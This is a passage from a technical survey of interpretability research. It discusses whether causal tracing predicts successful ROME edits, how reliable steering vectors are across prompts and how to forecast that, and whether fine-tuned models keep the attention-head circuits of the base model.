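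How much a layer contributes now doesn't determine how much it could contribute after an edit. Suppose the score for "Seattle" minus the score for "Paris" is the sum of contributions from two layers, 1 from layer 5 and 4 from layer 17. Tracing correctly identifies layer 17 as the more important one. But an editor who can choose any value could change either contribution to −6. Editing layer 5 gives $-6 + 4 = -2$ and editing layer 17 gives $1 - 6 = -5$, so the model answers "Paris" in both cases.

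Real layers are less simple, because later ones take the output of earlier ones as input. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from several others, but they find this surprising, since rearranging a model's layers usually damages it badly. Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that rearranging layers does little damage, and conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, we shouldn't expect tracing to identify one middle layer as the best to edit, but the conjecture doesn't explain why ROME also works well outside the middle layers.

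Tracing was more useful for choosing a position in the text. It identified the end of the subject's name, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other words. Hase and colleagues note that this is also a comparison of averages, and that comparing fact by fact would give stronger evidence.

Zhang and Nanda found that the noise used in tracing exaggerates the role of the middle MLP layers, which could distort the results, but Hase and colleagues got similar ones when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Hase and colleagues' experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relation might differ for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

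Researchers kept using tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found higher scores in the first MLP layer, and edited that layer. This was a check that ROME and related methods suited the model, but it didn't test whether tracing predicts which edits will succeed.

### How steering varies between prompts

The usual way to steer a model is to add a vector that separates two kinds of answer. For honesty, one question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. If $a(x, y)$ stands for the activations at one layer when answer $y$ follows question $x$, the steering vector is

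$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

where $y_i^+$ shows the trait and $y_i^-$ doesn't. On new prompts, the developer adds $\lambda v$ at that layer, and a larger $\lambda$ steers more strongly.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 sets of two-answer questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They varied the steering strength $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the desired answer's score rose relative to the other answer's. In every set, the slope varied widely between questions. In several sets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the desired answer on those questions.

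Part of the variation came from how the questions presented the answers. Some traits were easier to steer when the desired answer was option A, and others when it was option B. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. Balancing removes the average difference between A and B from the vector, but the same vector can still have a larger effect when the desired answer is one letter than when it is the other.

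They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and applied vectors made without those instructions. Traits that were easy to steer before were usually easy to steer under the new instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. This forecast is useful, but it predicts one measured effect from another and doesn't require any knowledge of the mediator. Vectors tended to carry over less well the more the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, although this relation was weak. This is a drawback because developers often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

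### Forecasting which traits will respond

We can sometimes judge a steering vector before using it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the differences that are averaged to make the vector. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, so they agree closely. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but it represents neither question well because each difference has a similarity of only 0.32 with it.

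Across 36 sets of questions, steering vectors had larger effects and pushed fewer answers the wrong way when the activation differences used to make them pointed in more similar directions. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. A developer can calculate both measures from the examples used to make the vector, without steering the model.

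But each measure gives only one number per trait, so it doesn't identify which answers will move the wrong way, as about a third of all answers did. Braun and colleagues tested only one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, on multiple-choice questions. Braun (2026) suggests in a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering fails when no single direction captures how the model represents a trait. The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it.

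*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the *logit lens* to predict the effect of steering on answers about facts. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, to the activations of an earlier layer. Billa measured how often the right word already had the highest score there. In 24 groups of prompts, each with two possible answers, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how strongly steering could change the answer, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

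A steering vector added to the residual stream can reach the output without going through the later layers. If those layers' outputs change little in response, the vector adds roughly its logit lens scores to the model's output scores. The logit lens therefore gives information about the link from the mediator to the output, which a probe doesn't. A trained probe could identify the answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, steering towards Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer did nothing.

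The correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. Some groups had almost no accuracy under the logit lens and almost no response to steering, which raises the correlation. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in several others. Across five groups that differed in format and number of possible answers, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. For geography questions, steering at the layer selected by the method produced only 0.1% of the best possible effect.

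In another failure, the logit lens was right on half of the prompts about gender, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa points out that the probability was already about 0.4, but it could still have risen much further.

### Watching the first few words

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether steering would succeed on each prompt. They steered three small language models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question, at many different strengths. Another model classified each of the 1.4 million answers as lacking the concept, showing it while still answering the prompt coherently, or made incoherent by steering. As the strength increased, the share of successes rose and then fell. Overall, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method.

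The predictor runs the steered model for only a few words, then processes the same text without steering and compares the activations at several layers. Since the text is the same, any difference comes from the steering. The comparison shows how the added vector's effect spreads through the network. The direction of the resulting change was more informative than its size.

Fan and colleagues measured the predictor's success by F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of an outcome's cases the predictor detects with how often it is right when it predicts that outcome. For vectors made from average differences, F1 averaged about 0.8 across the three outcomes on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The predictor identified incoherent answers most reliably, and misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as attempts that were too weak.

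This helps in choosing a strength. By trying up to 20 of the most promising strengths, Fan and colleagues achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating only 11% as much text. But like Huang and colleagues' methods for detecting wrong answers, the prediction requires running the model on the new prompt, and it also requires steering the model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the predictions all concern one fixed chat context. The researchers planned to compare their own method with Fan and colleagues' predictor on agents, but they lacked the labels needed to train the predictor.

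### The same circuit after further training

Further training could leave a mediator in place, change its role or replace it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using prompts that describe objects in seven boxes. The model has to say what one of the boxes contains. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. Some heads find the position of the right box in the list, others pass this position on, and the last group uses it to fetch the object.

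They then tested these 72 heads in three models that other training had produced from Llama-7B. Vicuna had learned from conversations, and Goat and FLoat from arithmetic. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
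| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right, so the circuit survived training. The groups of heads also kept their roles. This is a successful prediction about changed weights because the researchers found the circuit in the original model and didn't adjust it for the others.

The ratios overstate how much of the improvement the circuit explains. If the 72 heads had not improved in Goat, they would still have scored 0.66, or 80% of the whole model's accuracy. They actually gained 0.07, while the whole model gained 0.16. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found about 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads had the same kinds of roles as the original ones.

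To see which step had improved, the researchers ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompt, recorded the output of a group of attention heads in Goat, and patched it into Llama-7B's run. This measures an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, with training as the cause and the heads' output as the mediator. The mediator takes the value that training would have given it, while the rest of the network keeps its old weights.

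Replacing the output of Llama-7B's object-fetching heads with the output of the same heads in Goat, the trained model, raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat's level. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably. The object-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their output in Goat also includes any improvement in the earlier steps. The full recovery therefore doesn't mean that training mainly changed those heads. The test does show that the two models represent this information in compatible ways, since otherwise the patch would probably have lowered accuracy.

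Knowing the original circuit would have helped someone predict how the trained models track objects, but not how well. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and training on conversations by only one, a difference we could not predict from the description of the 72 heads. We would also need to know how the training examples change the weights. Prakash and colleagues studied only one task and three trained models, and they say more cases are needed to tell whether such persistence is typical.

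Steering vectors can also still work after much more training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed directions for four personality traits through the development of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. Directions found early in its initial training still changed how strongly the finished model showed the traits. The directions shifted before settling, and later training weakened the traits, mostly during a stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. Someone using an early direction to steer the finished model would therefore have had to measure again how strongly the model showed the trait.
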